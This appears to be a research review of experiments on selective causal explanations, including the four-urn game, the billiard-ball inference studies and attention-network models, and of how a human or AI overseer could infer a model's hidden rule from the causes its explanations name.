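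Often the explainer doesn't know what the listener wants to do. For such cases, Harding and colleagues imagine a manipulation game. The listener picks one feature, chance sets the circumstances, and the listener scores a point if changing that feature changes the outcome. Suppose A is coloured 90% of the time and D 10%. If the rule is "A and D", changing D works whenever A is coloured, which is 90% of the time, and changing A works only 10% of the time. If the rule is "A or D", these percentages are reversed. The best feature to name is therefore the rare one when the outcome needs both and the common one when either is enough.

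So both patterns in people's judgements follow from an attempt to be useful. Harding and colleagues also show that the effect-size model is closely related to this game, but uses alternatives near the actual case instead of random circumstances. This gives a reason to use the model's scores even if the listener doesn't care how people usually talk. However, the argument rests on small invented examples, and the paper reports no new experiment.

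An overseer's known purpose is to find the rule, and that can call for a different explanation. The manipulation game favours C when played with the full rule of the four-urn game, because changing C's ball changes the outcome 91% of the time, against 54% for D and 6% for A. But an overseer who has seen the ten draws probably already suspects C. In the win with all four balls coloured, "because of C" would not rule out the wrong rule "C". "Because of A and D" is also true if each complete route counts as a cause, and taken literally it rules out "C". On this account, "because of A and D" would be the better explanation despite its lower causal strength score, provided that the overseer draws the right conclusion from it.

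Harding and colleagues also question the demand that an explanation contain nothing superfluous. If two flatmates each drank enough of Bob's milk for him to notice, naming one of them is a complete explanation by Halpern and Pearl's standard. But Bob wants to speak to everyone responsible, so he needs both names. The same reasoning supports giving "C and D" as the explanation of a loss, because the overseer then learns about two features that the rule uses.

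### Choosing what the recipient finds relevant

AI researchers have also tried letting the recipient's views decide what an explanation shows. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses Miller's complaint that explainable AI lacked the selectivity of human explanations. It lists three possible grounds for selecting a feature: whether the recipient would find it relevant, would find it surprising, or could change it. The experiments tested only relevance.

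People judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with help from BERT, a small language model by today's standards. The researchers trained it on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85% of the time. A standard method called LIME picked out the ten words that mattered most to each prediction. These words, highlighted in colour, were the unselective explanation.

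To make the explanation selective, the researchers first asked people which words they found relevant in ten sample reviews. They used the answers to train a second, simpler model to predict which words the person would find relevant in new reviews. The display then greyed out the other highlighted words. In the first study, with 118 participants, those who saw selective explanations had supplied the relevance judgements themselves. In the second, with 161 participants, the judgements came from a panel of similar users.

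Lai and colleagues found evidence that selective explanations led to better decisions and made people less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. People also felt they understood the model better. Some of the benefit seems to have come from being able to give input, which made the AI seem more useful but also added to people's workload.

These results concern how well people judged the reviews and how they felt about the model. A feeling of understanding is weak evidence that someone could state the model's rule, and the method could make the rule harder to find. If a model treats a certain actor's name as a sign of a bad review, most people would call the name irrelevant, so the display would grey out the word that reveals the rule.

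Lai and colleagues recognise the danger. They greyed words out instead of removing them, because removal would have hidden how the model worked, and they suggest keeping the original explanation intact when accuracy about the model is critical. For finding errors in a model, they recommend selecting the features that surprise the recipient. These features are abnormal in a different sense from D's coloured ball in the urn game, which rarely comes up. The actor's name may appear often, but it is still abnormal because nobody expects the model to use it.

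## Whether selective explanations help people find the rule

Navarre and colleagues showed people the ten draws of the four-urn game and gave some of them the explanations the scoring models picked. Selective explanations helped people predict the game's outcomes, and unselective ones made their predictions worse. But hardly anyone seems to have found the exact rule, and the most common answer, "C", was wrong.

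### The three groups

Navarre and colleagues recruited 298 people online in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and randomly assigned them to three groups. The first group, of 103 people, saw only the draws and their outcomes. The second, of 97, also received selective explanations, and the third, of 98, received unselective ones.

All participants first learned how the urns worked and played a simpler game with two urns. They then made ten practice draws without outcomes, to learn roughly how often each urn gave a coloured ball. The two groups with explanations also saw a few examples, which the researchers chose so that selective and unselective explanations would be the same.

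Participants then saw the ten draws with their outcomes. In the selective group, a typical message was "Here you won because you drew a colored ball from urn C!", and dotted boxes marked the balls it mentioned. The unselective group saw messages and boxes in the same form, but the computer picked the cause for each distinct draw at random from the researchers' list, excluding the one shown to the selective group. It reused that cause whenever the same draw came up again.

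| Coloured balls | Outcome | Times seen | Selective explanation | Possible unselective explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | loss | 4 | C and D | C; D |
| A, C | win | 4 | C | A and C |
| B | loss | 1 | C | A; D; A and D; A and C; A, C and D |
| A, B, C, D | win | 1 | C | A; D; A and D; A and C; C and D; A, C and D |

Finally, each person marked all 16 combinations as wins or losses and scored a point for each correct answer. The ten draws stayed on the screen, so people could copy four of the 16 answers. Someone who did this and guessed the other 12 would score 10 on average.

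In their 2023 poster, Navarre and colleagues say they had expected both selective and unselective explanations to help, and selective ones to help at least as much. They had not predicted that unselective explanations would do harm.

### How large the effects were

The researchers analysed the predictions with a logistic regression, which estimates the log odds of a correct answer and allows for some people being better at the task than others. For observation alone, the estimate was 1.116, which corresponds to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−1.116), or 75%. Selective explanations raised the log odds by 0.320, and unselective ones lowered them by 0.293.

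| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Log odds of a correct answer | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective explanations | 12.76 | 1.435 | 81% |
| Observation alone | 11.93 | 1.116 | 75% |
| Unselective explanations | 11.01 | 0.823 | 69% |

The percentages are for a person of average ability. Both differences from observation alone are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 for selective explanations and 0.004 for unselective ones), but their size is uncertain. Judging by the standard errors, selective explanations raised accuracy by between 2 and 8.5 percentage points, and unselective ones lowered it by between 2 and 10.

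Selective explanations added less than one correct prediction out of 16. Because copying and guessing already give 10 points, the improvement is better judged by how far people scored above that level. People with observation alone scored 1.93 points above it, and people with selective explanations scored 2.76 above it, which is over 40% more.

### The rules people settled on

A person's 16 answers amount to a complete rule, so the researchers could see which rule each person had followed, whether or not the person could have stated it. Their chart of the most common ones gives these totals for the three groups together:

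| Rule implied by the answers | People | Score out of 16 | Random draws it predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| "C" | 86 | 14 | 94.6% |
| "A and C" | 36 | 10 | 90.6% |
| "C or D" | 21 | 14 | 99.4% |
| Every combination wins | 21 | 10 | 45.4% |
| At least two of A, C and D | 5 | 14 | 96.4% |
| Any other rule | 129 | about 10.9 on average | varies |

The true rule is not among those named in the chart. Five people gave the rarest named rule, so probably no more than about five of the 298 gave the true one.

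"C" was the most common answer among people who saw selective explanations and among those who only observed, but not among those who saw unselective explanations. According to Konuk's thesis, nearly half of the selective group answered "C", a larger share than in the observation-only group. This is odd, because the selective group had read four times that they lost "because of C and D", which rules out that answer.

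In a later summary of the experiment, Konuk overstates this result by writing that people with selective explanations "inferred the correct rule significantly more often" than people without explanations. The researchers measured the number of correct predictions, which can rise while more people settle on the same wrong rule. Someone who switches from guessing to the rule "C" gains four points. If about a fifth of a group did this, the group's average would rise by 0.83, equal to the whole benefit of selective explanations, even if nobody had learned anything about A and D.

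The existing data could show how much of the benefit arose this way. The rule "C" alone gives the wrong answer for only two combinations, those with A and D coloured and C white. If selective explanations taught people the rest of the rule, the selective group should have done better on those two. Navarre and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also let people describe their rule in words at the end but don't report the descriptions.

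The 21 people who marked every combination as a win are another reason for caution. Five losses were still on their screens, so they may not have been trying. If one group had more of them by chance, they would have distorted the averages. Repeating the analysis without them would show whether they did.

The scoring also gives every combination the same weight, however rarely it occurs. "A and C" scores no better than copying and guessing, yet it would be right on nine out of ten random draws. In their June 2024 slides, Navarre and colleagues also plot accuracy weighted by how likely each combination is, but they report no test of whether the groups differ on that measure. The unweighted score is more relevant to an overseer who worries about a model's behaviour in rare cases.

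### Whether pointing at C would have been enough

Selective explanations may have helped simply by drawing attention to the right urn. Over the ten draws, C appeared in every selective explanation, D in four and A in none, although the rule uses A. In the unselective explanations, C appeared about seven times on average, A five or six times and D about three times. B appeared in neither kind. The two groups read about different urns, but their explanations were about equally long, averaging 1.4 urns per message in the selective group and 1.6 in the unselective group.

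In this game, someone who looks only at C gets 14 out of 16. Konuk similarly notes that simulated learners happen to benefit in this task from settling on the first pattern that fits.

An experiment could test this by adding a group that sees the dotted boxes around the same balls but no sentence about causes. If that group scored as well as the selective group, attention would be enough to explain the benefit. Another test could change the rule to "A and D, or B and C". No answer based on a single urn scores more than 11 under that rule, so people could do well only by learning how several urns work together.

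If selective explanations help mostly by directing people's attention to particular features, an overseer might not mind, because knowing which feature to look at is very useful when there are hundreds. But it would mean that the explanations had taught people little about how the features combine.

### What the comparison with unselective explanations can show

The poor result for unselective explanations is harder to interpret. In the win with A and C coloured, C was the only actual cause, so the unselective group was given "A and C" instead. All 98 people in the group therefore read four times that A had helped them win when it hadn't. These false messages, rather than true but badly chosen explanations, may have caused some of the harm. A new experiment could avoid the problem by using only draws with at least two actual causes.

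The unselective group also never saw the highest-scoring cause. An explainer who picked causes at random would sometimes name it, and would probably do less harm. So the score of 11.01 reflects the effect of always leaving out the best cause. To measure the effect of arbitrary choice, the computer should pick from the full list.

The experiment compared short explanations with other short explanations and with none, but no group received a complete list of causes. It therefore gives no reason to think that a short, well-chosen explanation is better than a complete one. For the win with all four balls coloured, a complete list might read "because of C, and also because of A and D", and a reader could almost copy the rule from that one message. Adding a group with complete lists would show how much scores drop when explanations leave out causes, and a group that is simply told the rule would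 show how high people score when they have nothing to infer.

Two other features of the design limit how far the result extends:

- Everyone saw the same four distinct cases, and because both scoring models agreed on these, the best explanation was unusually clear. Giving different people different draws would show whether the benefit depends on this set.
- The explanations came from a calculation that used the true rule. Many real explainers know the rule only in part. An experimenter could test this by letting some people learn the game from a limited number of draws and then having them explain it to others.

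### Learning from true explanations that nobody selected

Nam and colleagues also gave people true explanations without selecting the most important causes, and theirs helped a great deal. People had to decide, for each pair of components in a three-part device (A, B and C), whether one activated the other and, if so, which. There were 25 possible devices. A component with no link into it activated by itself half the time, and each link passed activation on 90% of the time.

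People knew that the robot giving the explanations was always truthful but not always as informative as it could be. It might tell them that "B activated because A activated", or that B activated, but not because of C. It also made claims about what would have happened if another component had been active. Each person studied six devices. Fifty people only watched the devices, 53 only read explanations, and 53 did both.

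Averaged over all trials, the watchers' odds of a correct answer were about half those of people with explanations alone. The explanations seem to have helped partly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers. Watchers changed a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of their responses, and people with explanations alone did so in 6.6%.

Seeing the device in addition to the explanations made no detectable difference, although it would have helped an ideal learner. Nam and colleagues compared each person's answers with those of two ideal learners, one that used all the evidence and one that used only the explanations. The explan-only learner was the better match for 48 of the 53 people who had both kinds of evidence. The researchers suggest that people may have relied too much on the explanations because they knew the explanations were true. An overseer can't assume that a real model's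 explanations are true, and someone who stops looking at the cases won't notice when an explanation conflicts with them.

People also inferred more from the explanations than the robot had told them. After learning that B activated but not because of C, they tended to conclude that A activates B. They chose this link in 31% of responses and the reverse link in 22%, whereas the ideal learner leaned toward the reverse link.

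Unselective explanations probably helped here and not in the urn game because each one contained more of the answer. If B activated because A did, there must be a route from A to B, and people had to find these routes. "You won because of A" only reveals that A is in the rule, not whether A is enough alone or needs another coloured ball. Nam and colleagues also point out that their explanations revealed the direction of a link, while people who watched saw only which components had lit up. Some of the benefit may come from this extra information. The study is good evidence that people can learn a system's structure from short true explanations, but it can't show whether selecting the most important cause makes explanations better.

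### Explanations for artificial agents

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tried something similar with small neural networks that learned by trial and error in simulated rooms. These agents came before today's language-model agents and learned very differently, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In the basic task, a room contained four objects, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. For example, one object might be the only green one, while its size and texture each matched another object's. During training, a program produced a sentence describing the objects or explaining why the agent's choice was right or wrong. The agent had to predict this sentence as an extra task but did not receive it as an input, so it needed no explanations during testing.

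Agents that trained with explanations solved the task more than 90% of the time in both flat and three-dimensional rooms. Without explanations, agents learned part of the task in the flat rooms and stayed near chance in the three-dimensional ones.

A second experiment is closer to the problem of inferring a hidden rule. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards fitted three rules equally well. The researchers then tested the agents in rooms where one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape, or only texture, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time.

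This shows that naming one feature can determine which of several equally good rules a learner adopts. The training rewards were compatible with all three rules, so no single rule was correct, and the agents followed whichever feature the researchers chose to mention. An overseer who learned this way would adopt the explainer's preferred rule, whether or not the model used it.

In a third experiment, the agents could change an object's colour, shape or texture and see which kind of difference earned the reward. They had three trials to experiment and a fourth, worth ten times as much, to use what they had learned. Only the agents trained with explanations learned to run these experiments. The explanations directly identified which kind of difference counted, so they were much more informative than "because of C". The result therefore doesn't show that an agent could learn to experiment from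 selective explanations alone.

### Other rules and explanations written by people

The poster, the conference paper, the two sets of slides and Konuk's thesis all report data from the same 298 people, so they count as one experiment. The thesis adds a new model of the results but no data on other rules.

In their July 2024 slides, Navarre and colleagues propose repeating the task with simpler and more complicated rules as a next step. In the paper, they add that later versions should include games in which selective explanations would lead a perfect reasoner to exactly the right rule. The selective explanations in the present game would not, since the researchers' simulated guesser still ranked "C" first after receiving them.

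The other step is to collect explanations from some participants and give them to others, because the scores do not always match what people say, especially about losses. *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025) found further mismatches when 284 people explained events without being able to see every cause. Participants inferred the hidden causes from the available evidence and then cited them more often than a model built from existing theories predicted. A follow-up with 215 people, *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution*, varied how rare the causes were and how much the outcome revealed about the hidden ones.

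People may cite hidden causes so that the listener doesn't have to infer them. If so, human explanations could be more useful than computed ones when the listener can't see every feature. The urn game couldn't test this, because the player saw all four balls in every draw. A version that hid one ball from the player but not from the explainer would show whether the causes people choose help more than the highest-scoring cause.

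## How a reader gets from a named cause to a rule

People who read selective explanations of the urn game predicted its outcomes better than people who only observed the game, although no explanation stated the rule. Researchers have proposed two accounts of this. In reverse-engineering, the reader asks which rule would have led an explainer to name this cause. In the attention account, the explanation only directs the reader to certain features, and the reader then learns from the cases as usual. Reverse-engineering is easiest to see with two causes and two possible rules.

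### Two causes and two possible rules

Suppose your flatmate Suzy has applied to medical school. You know that she was likely to pass the physiology test and unlikely to pass anatomy, but you can't remember whether she needed both passes or only one. She tells you, "I got in because I passed anatomy!" You would probably conclude that she needed both. If one pass had been enough, she would more naturally have mentioned physiology.

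*Inference From Explanation* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, 2022) tested whether people draw this kind of conclusion. Participants watched animations in which two billiard balls rolled towards a third. Each ball first had to get past a blocker, and one blocker let balls through 80% of the time, the other 20%. In one layout, the third ball went through a gate only if both balls hit it, while in the other, one hit was enough. Some participants saw a different story, in which two office workers set off a motion detector after their boss had told one of them to stay away. The abnormal cause in that story was the worker who disobeyed.

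Participants first explained both layouts themselves, choosing which of the two causes to name. They then saw a scene in which both balls had got through, but the part showing the layout was hidden. Ben, a fictional viewer who had seen the whole scene, named one ball as the cause. Participants moved a slider to show which layout they thought Ben had seen. The researchers recruited 213 people and analysed the answers of the 143 who passed the comprehension checks.

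| Cause that Ben named | Average rating (0 = one cause is enough, 100 = both are necessary) |
|---|---|
| The abnormal one | 74 |
| The normal one | 27 |

The billiard balls and the office workers gave nearly the same results. (When Navarre and colleagues cite this finding in their paper, they report it the wrong way round.)

The participants' own explanations show why the inference works. When the outcome needed both causes, 87% of them named the abnormal one, compared with 33% when one cause was enough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, turns these percentages into a prediction. If both layouts are equally likely to begin with, then

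P(both necessary, given that Ben named the abnormal cause) = (0.87 × 0.5) / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725,

which is very close to the average rating of 74. For the normal cause, the percentages are 13% and 67%, and the same formula gives 0.16. Kirfel and colleagues print 0.275 instead, which matches the rating of 27 but doesn't follow from their data. So people were more cautious than Bayes' rule when Ben named the normal cause.

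In another experiment, 154 participants knew the layout and had to work out whether the named cause was the normal or the abnormal one. They could do this too, though with less confidence when one cause was enough. A listener who hears "because of A" but knows neither the layout nor how normal A is can infer only that either A is rare and the outcome needed both causes, or A is common and one was enough. An overseer who wants to learn a rule this way therefore has to know roughly how often each feature occurs.

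### Whose habits the listener relies on

Listeners could consider which cause they would have named themselves, or which cause people generally name. The data suggest that they do some of both. Of the 143 participants, 80 had named the abnormal cause when both causes were necessary and the normal cause when either was enough. Their ratings differed by 59 points depending on which cause Ben named. Another 44 had named the abnormal cause in both layouts, and 16 had named the normal cause in both. The difference in each of these groups was only about 31 points.

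If those 60 people had assumed that Ben would always choose as they did, they could not have inferred the rule from his explanation, because they chose the same cause under both rules. Kirfel and colleagues suggest that someone who chose the abnormal cause twice might still have favoured it less strongly in one layout than in the other. Konuk thinks people relied partly on their own habits and partly on what they knew of other people's habits.

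The explainer doesn't have to be talking to the listener. Konuk points out that you could draw the same conclusion about medical school from a note in a diary. Kirfel and colleagues also note that if everyone preferred to name the opposite causes, listeners who knew this could make all the same inferences. A model's explanations could therefore be informative even if the model doesn't choose causes as people do, but an overseer would have to find out how it does choose them.

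### Working backwards from an explanation

Navarre and colleagues extended this reasoning from two rules to all 65,536 rules of the four-urn game. Their simulated reader starts with a probability for each rule and updates it after every explained draw:

P(R | O, E) ∝ P(R) × P(E | O, R).

- R is a rule, O is a draw with its outcome, and E is the explanation.
- P(R) is the rule's probability before this draw. At the start it is higher for rules that use fewer urns, which is known as a simplicity prior.
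- P(E | O, R) is the likelihood, meaning the probability that an explainer who believed R would give this explanation.
- The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader drops every rule that gives the wrong outcome for the draw, then scales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

The difficulty is the likelihood. The models of causal selection give each cause a score, but a score isn't a probability. Navarre and colleagues convert the scores by squaring them and dividing by the total:

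P(E | O, R) = κ(E, O, R)² / Σ κ(Eᵢ, O, R)².

Here κ is the causal strength score from the Counterfactual Effect Size Model, and the sum covers every explanation that could have been given. Because κ is squared, if one cause scores twice as high as another, the imagined explainer is four times as likely to name it.

### One update, step by step

One explanation for the loss in which the balls from A and B were coloured is "because of C and D". Under the true rule, this pair scores 0.997. Under the rule "C", D has no effect, but the pair still scores 0.89, because whenever the balls from C and D are both white, C's ball is white and the player loses.

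An explainer could name any of 15 sets of urns, from A alone to all four together. When s, which controls how close the imagined alternatives stay to the actual draw, is 0.73, the squared scores of the 15 sets add up to 5.25 under the true rule and 4.92 under "C". The likelihood of the explanation is therefore 0.994 / 5.25 = 0.190 under the true rule and 0.796 / 4.92 = 0.162 under "C". The explanation raises the odds of the true rule over "C" by a factor of only about 1.17.

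This effect is small only because the explainer can name urns that played no part in the outcome. If the explainer could name only actual causes, someone who believed the rule "C" would never mention D, so a single explanation that mentions D would rule "C" out. A third reader might assume that the explainer names actual causes except in one message in 20, which names a random set of urns.

| What the reader assumes | Likelihood under the true rule | Likelihood under "C" | Change in the odds of the true rule against "C" |
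|---|---|---|---|
| Explainers may name any urns | 0.190 | 0.162 | × 1.17 |
| They name only actual causes, apart from one random message in 20 | 0.483 | 0.003 | × 145 |
| They name only actual causes | 0.505 | 0 | "C" is impossible |

Navarre and colleagues let the explainer name any urns. On that assumption, the other three selective explanations, which are all "because of C", favour the rule "C" or make almost no difference. They multiply the true rule's odds against "C" by 1.00 (the win with A and C coloured), 0.93 (the loss with only B coloured) and 0.70 (the win with all four coloured). Together, the four explanations multiply the odds by 0.76, so the simulated reader ends with slightly less reason to prefer the true rule to "C" than it would have had without any explanations.

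### What the simulated reader predicts

Selective explanations still move the true rule up the ranking, because they count against many other rules more heavily.

| | Selective explanations | Observation alone | Unselective explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final rank of the true rule | 14 | 67 | about 952 |
| Highest-ranked rule | "C" | "C" | varies |
| Simulated reader's expected score out of 16 | 11.65 | 10.00 | 10.36 |
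| People's mean score out of 16 | 12.76 | 11.93 | 11.01 |

The expected score is the average score of the remaining rules, weighted by their probabilities. For the unselective explanations, the figures are averages over the 60 possible combinations of messages, and "C" came first in only five of them.

The contrast between 14th and 67th overstates the improvement. Without explanations, rules that fit the draws and use the same number of urns are equally probable. Six of the fitting rules use one or two urns and another 67 use exactly three, so the true rule, which uses three, ties for 7th through 73rd place. Its rank of 67th reflects only the order in which the computer listed the tied rules. The middle of that range is 40th, so rising to 14th is still an improvement.

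The simulated reader also seems to give simplicity less weight than people do. It ranks "C" first, but "C" can't have much of the total probability, because the expected score is 10.00, no better than copying and guessing. People, by contrast, often chose "C".

A more serious mismatch is that the simulated reader does 0.36 points better with unselective explanations than with observation alone, whereas people did 0.92 points worse. The simulated reader probably benefits because the unselective explanations mention only A, C and D, the urns the rule uses. Since it allows for explainers who name irrelevant urns, it isn't badly misled when a message lists A as a cause of a win that was due to C alone.

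### Explanations as directions for where to look

Konuk, who helped build the simulated reader, argues in the 2025 thesis that reverse-engineering is the wrong account for a task this large. Learning from cases is already hard because there are so many features to track. If each explanation were more evidence to analyse, explanations would make learning harder, but they usually seem to make it easier.

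In the thesis's example, someone who knows nothing about tennis notices that players who scream loudly while serving tend to win points. A cousin who knows the game says, "They won because of their strong serves." The novice starts watching serve speed, finds that it predicts who wins, and stops attributing wins to the screaming, without having to wonder what theory of tennis the cousin holds.

Konuk turned this idea into a small neural network. It has one input for each urn, four units in a middle layer, and one output that predicts a win or a loss. A coloured ball enters as +1 and a white ball as −1. After each draw, a standard learning method adjusts every connection in the direction that reduces the error. An explanation changes only the size of the inputs:

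- an urn that the explanation names: input = ±1 × e^α
- an urn that it leaves out: input = ±1 × e^(−α)

The number α sets how strongly explanations direct attention. At α = 0, explanations have no effect, so the result is the same as with observation alone. The value that best fitted people's scores was 1.725, which multiplies the named inputs by 5.6 and the others by 0.18. For the loss with A and B coloured, the explanation "because of C and D" therefore changes the inputs from +1, +1, −1, −1 to about +0.18, +0.18, −5.6, −5.6. Each connection changes in proportion to its input, so those from C and D change more than 30 times as much as those from A and B.

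Each simulated person went through the ten draws in random order at least once and then predicted all 16 outcomes. Some went through them more than once, to reflect differences in how long people think.

| | Unselective explanations | Observation alone | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.01 | 11.93 | 12.76 |
| Network with α = 1 and one pass through the draws | 13.1 | 13.34 | 13.64 |
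| Network with the best-fitting settings | 12.47 | 13.4 | 13.61 |

Unlike the simulated reader, the network puts the three groups in the right order. With the best-fitting settings, unselective explanations lower its score by 0.93 points, compared with 0.92 for people. But selective explanations raise its score by only 0.21 points, about a quarter of the 0.83 that people gained.

### Weak points in the network's results

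The network scores higher than people in every group, by 0.85 to 1.47 points. Konuk attributes part of this gap to the network's fast learning, which is an advantage in this game. Slower learning brought its scores closer to people's in tests that the thesis mentions but doesn't report.

The fit is also not very impressive. The search adjusted two settings to match the differences between three group averages. Only two of those differences are independent, since the third follows from the others, and the network still failed to match one of them. The thesis gives the remaining squared error as about 0.6, marked as a placeholder, but the error calculated from its printed averages is about 0.76.

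At the fitted setting for thinking time, about 97% of the simulated people go through the draws only once, so differences in thinking time explain hardly any of the variation between them. The fitted value of the other setting, α, may be a compromise. In simulations with one pass, selective explanations helped most when α was about 0.5, while the harm from unselective ones kept growing as α increased, so a value large enough to reproduce the harm is too large to get the full benefit. The fitted α is 1.725, which the thesis incorrectly calls "lower" than the earlier value of 1.

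For these reasons, the network is best treated as a demonstration that directing attention can produce the right order of results, but it isn't yet a good model of how much explanations help.

### The popularity of "C"

Many people chose "C" even after reading that they had lost "because of C and D". Konuk compares this to visiting a house where only switch C controls a light. If your host says the light is off because switches C and D are off, you can be sure the host doesn't think C is the only switch that matters. A reader who reverse-engineers explanations should reject the rule "C" in the same way.

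The simulated reader avoids this conclusion only by allowing irrelevant urns into an explanation, which Konuk considers a highly non-standard use of the scoring models. In the attention account, the explanation "C and D" nudges the learner towards D on one kind of draw, while the other three explanations all push the learner towards C. No single explanation can eliminate a rule, which could explain how people end up with "C". However, Konuk reports only the network's accuracy, not how many simulated people settled on "C", so the thesis supports this step by argument alone.

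### The harm from unselective explanations

Konuk adds that any settings under which the simulated reader ranks the rule "C" highest also make unselective explanations better than observation alone. If so, adjusting the settings can't fix that version of reverse-engineering.

The attention account has a similar weakness. When α was about 0.1, both kinds of explanation improved the network's score, apparently because even a poor explanation draws attention away from the irrelevant urn B. Harm appears only when explanations direct attention more strongly. The account's advantage is that a single value of α can produce both a benefit from selective explanations and harm from unselective ones.

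A stricter form of reverse-engineering predicts the harm. Everyone in the unselective group read the false message that they had won "because of A and C". A reader who assumes that explainers name only actual causes will rule out the true rule and the rule "C". The only remaining rule that fits the draws and uses at most two urns is "A and C". It scores 10 out of 16, well below the average for observation alone.

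So strict readers would suffer the harm, and lenient readers would keep "C". The best defense of reverse-engineering is that the experiment may have included both kinds of readers, and some people who paid little attention to the explanations. Konuk's argument about settings applies when everyone reads explanations the same way. Nobody seems to have fitted a mixture of readers to the data. A mixture would have extra settings to adjust, so to be convincing it would need to predict the results of a new experiment.

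### How much computing each account needs

To update on one explained draw, a reader who considers every rule and every explanation needs 65,536 × 15 = 983,040 causal strength scores, more than anyone computes in their head. With ten features there would be 2^1024 possible rules, a number with more than 300 digits and too many for any computer to go through. By contrast, the attention network only has to multiply its inputs before learning as usual.

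This is a strong objection to the idea that people carry out the full calculation, but reverse-engineering doesn't require that. Kirfel and colleagues say they don't mean that people compute Bayes' rule. People might think of two or three plausible rules and ask which best fits the explanation. Konuk replies that a short list may leave out the right rule, and that people can only roughly guess how likely an explainer would be to say a given thing.

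Konuk also sketches a way to reverse-engineer explanations without listing rules. A network would learn from both its error in predicting the outcome and the gap between its own causal score for the named feature and a target level. Training would adjust the network's connections until it predicted the outcome and gave the named feature enough importance. Konuk leaves this version for future work, but it shows that the amount of computation required is an objection only to the form of reverse-engineering that lists rules.

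### Why both accounts may be right

The billiard-ball experiment is hard to explain with the attention account, because participants drew opposite conclusions from the same scene depending on whether Ben had named the likely ball or the unlikely one. The network's only information about how usual a feature is comes from how often it appears in the cases. It can learn that a ball matters, but it can't infer from being directed to the rare ball that the outcome required both.

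Konuk accepts that reverse-engineering is realistic in such simple situations. People probably work backwards from an explanation when they have only a couple of rules in mind, and rely more on where their attention is directed when there are too many to compare. The urn experiment can't show at what point people shift from one to the other.

A new experiment could test whether players reverse-engineer the rule from an explanation or whether explanations only direct their attention. All players would see the same draws and explanations, but one group would be told that coloured balls are rare in D and another that they are common. The groups should infer different rules if players are reverse-engineering, and give much the same answers if explanations only direct attention.

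### An AI overseer with computing power to spare

The two accounts suggest different uses of explanations for an AI overseer that can compute far more than a person. If explanations mainly save effort by directing attention, they are less useful to an overseer that can examine every feature, and it might do better to ask for a complete list of causes. If explanations also carry information about how features combine, the overseer could learn more from them than people do.

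For four urns, a computer can easily calculate a million scores per explained case. Larger problems are manageable if the overseer can assume that the rule uses only a few features. With 20 features, there are fewer than 292,000 rules that use at most three of them. If an explanation names one or two features, there are 210 possible explanations, so each case needs about 61 million scores. With 1,000 features, there are as many as 42 billion such rules.

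At that size the overseer could combine the two approaches by shortlisting the features that come up repeatedly in the explanations, then comparing only the rules that use those features. The rule may depend on a feature that the explanations never mention, just as the selective explanations of the urn game never mentioned A. The overseer should therefore add a few unmentioned features to the shortlist and test whether they improve its predictions.

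Even with enough computing power, an overseer still needs to know how likely the model is to name each cause under each rule. The scores in the simulated reader describe how people choose causes, and an AI model may choose differently. Kirfel and colleagues avoided this problem in their calculation by using the percentages of people who had actually named each cause. An overseer could do the same by collecting a model's explanations of decisions whose rule is already known and counting which causes the model names. The counts would help only if the model explained its other decisions in the same way.

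An overseer should also avoid giving any explanation a likelihood of zero. If it did, reading "because of A and C" in the urn game would make it discard the true rule, whatever evidence came later. If it instead allowed for one careless message in 20, the true rule would become much less probable but not impossible. When a model always gives the same explanation for the same case, a second copy adds no evidence, and an overseer that counted it as new would become too confident.

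An overseer built on a language model might be drawn towards whichever features an explanation names, as people may have been. The urn and billiard-ball experiments had only human participants, so they can't show whether this happens. A sensible precaution would be to have the overseer write down its candidate rules before it reads the explanations, then calculate the likelihoods with a program instead of judging them by impression.

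## When true explanations mislead

People who read unselective explanations of the urn game predicted its outcomes worse than people who read none. The researchers picked those explanations at random from their list of actual causes, always leaving out the highest-scoring cause. The list in the slides by Navarre and colleagues allows 60 different sets of messages (5 × 1 × 2 × 6) for the four distinct draws, and each person in the group saw one set.

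### One of the 60 sets

A diagram in the paper by Navarre and colleagues shows one of these sets.

| Coloured balls | Outcome | Cause given | True under the real rule? | True under "A and C"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | win | A and C | no, C alone caused it | yes |
| A, B | loss | C | yes | yes |
| B | loss | A and C | loosely, since A mattered only together with D | yes |
| A, B, C, D | win | A | yes, as part of a cause | yes |

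The wrong rule "A and C" fits all four outcomes and makes every message true, while the real rule makes at least one of them false. Someone who trusted these messages would have good reason to choose "A and C" and would score only 10.

Few people can have been misled in exactly this way, because 56 of the 60 sets mention D. A literal reader of those 56 sets has to reject "A and C" as well. The simplest rules left use A, C and D, and those in which a coloured ball never hurts score 12 or 14. One of them, "at least two of A, C and D", makes every message in all 60 sets true, if a message counts as true whenever each urn it names played some part. It scores 14, the same as "C".

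A reader who took every message literally and kept looking for a rule that fitted them all could have scored above the average for observation alone. Hardly anyone gave the rule "at least two of A, C and D". The false message about A and C mainly misleads readers who stop looking once they have read it, which is easy to do after seeing it four times.

The group probably lost most of its points by moving away from "C", which was popular in the other two groups but not in this one. If 23% of a group switched from "C" to "A and C", its average would fall by 0.92 points, which would account for all of the harm.

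### Three ways the harm could arise

Readers may have taken "because" to mean "mainly because". Navarre and colleagues used the same wording for both kinds of explanation, and note that "X because Y" can either single out the main cause or just mention a cause. One example is the win with all four balls coloured and the message "because of A". Under the real rule, A is a minor cause of this win, with a causal strength score of 0.10 on the effect-size model, against 0.48 for C. But if the rule were "A and either C or D", A would be the main cause, with a score of 0.63. A reader who takes the message to mean "mainly because of A" therefore has a reason to believe that nobody can win without A, and will get four of the 16 combinations wrong. An experimenter could test this by changing the wording to "A was one of the balls that helped you win", which should reduce the harm if readers had been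 assuming "mainly".

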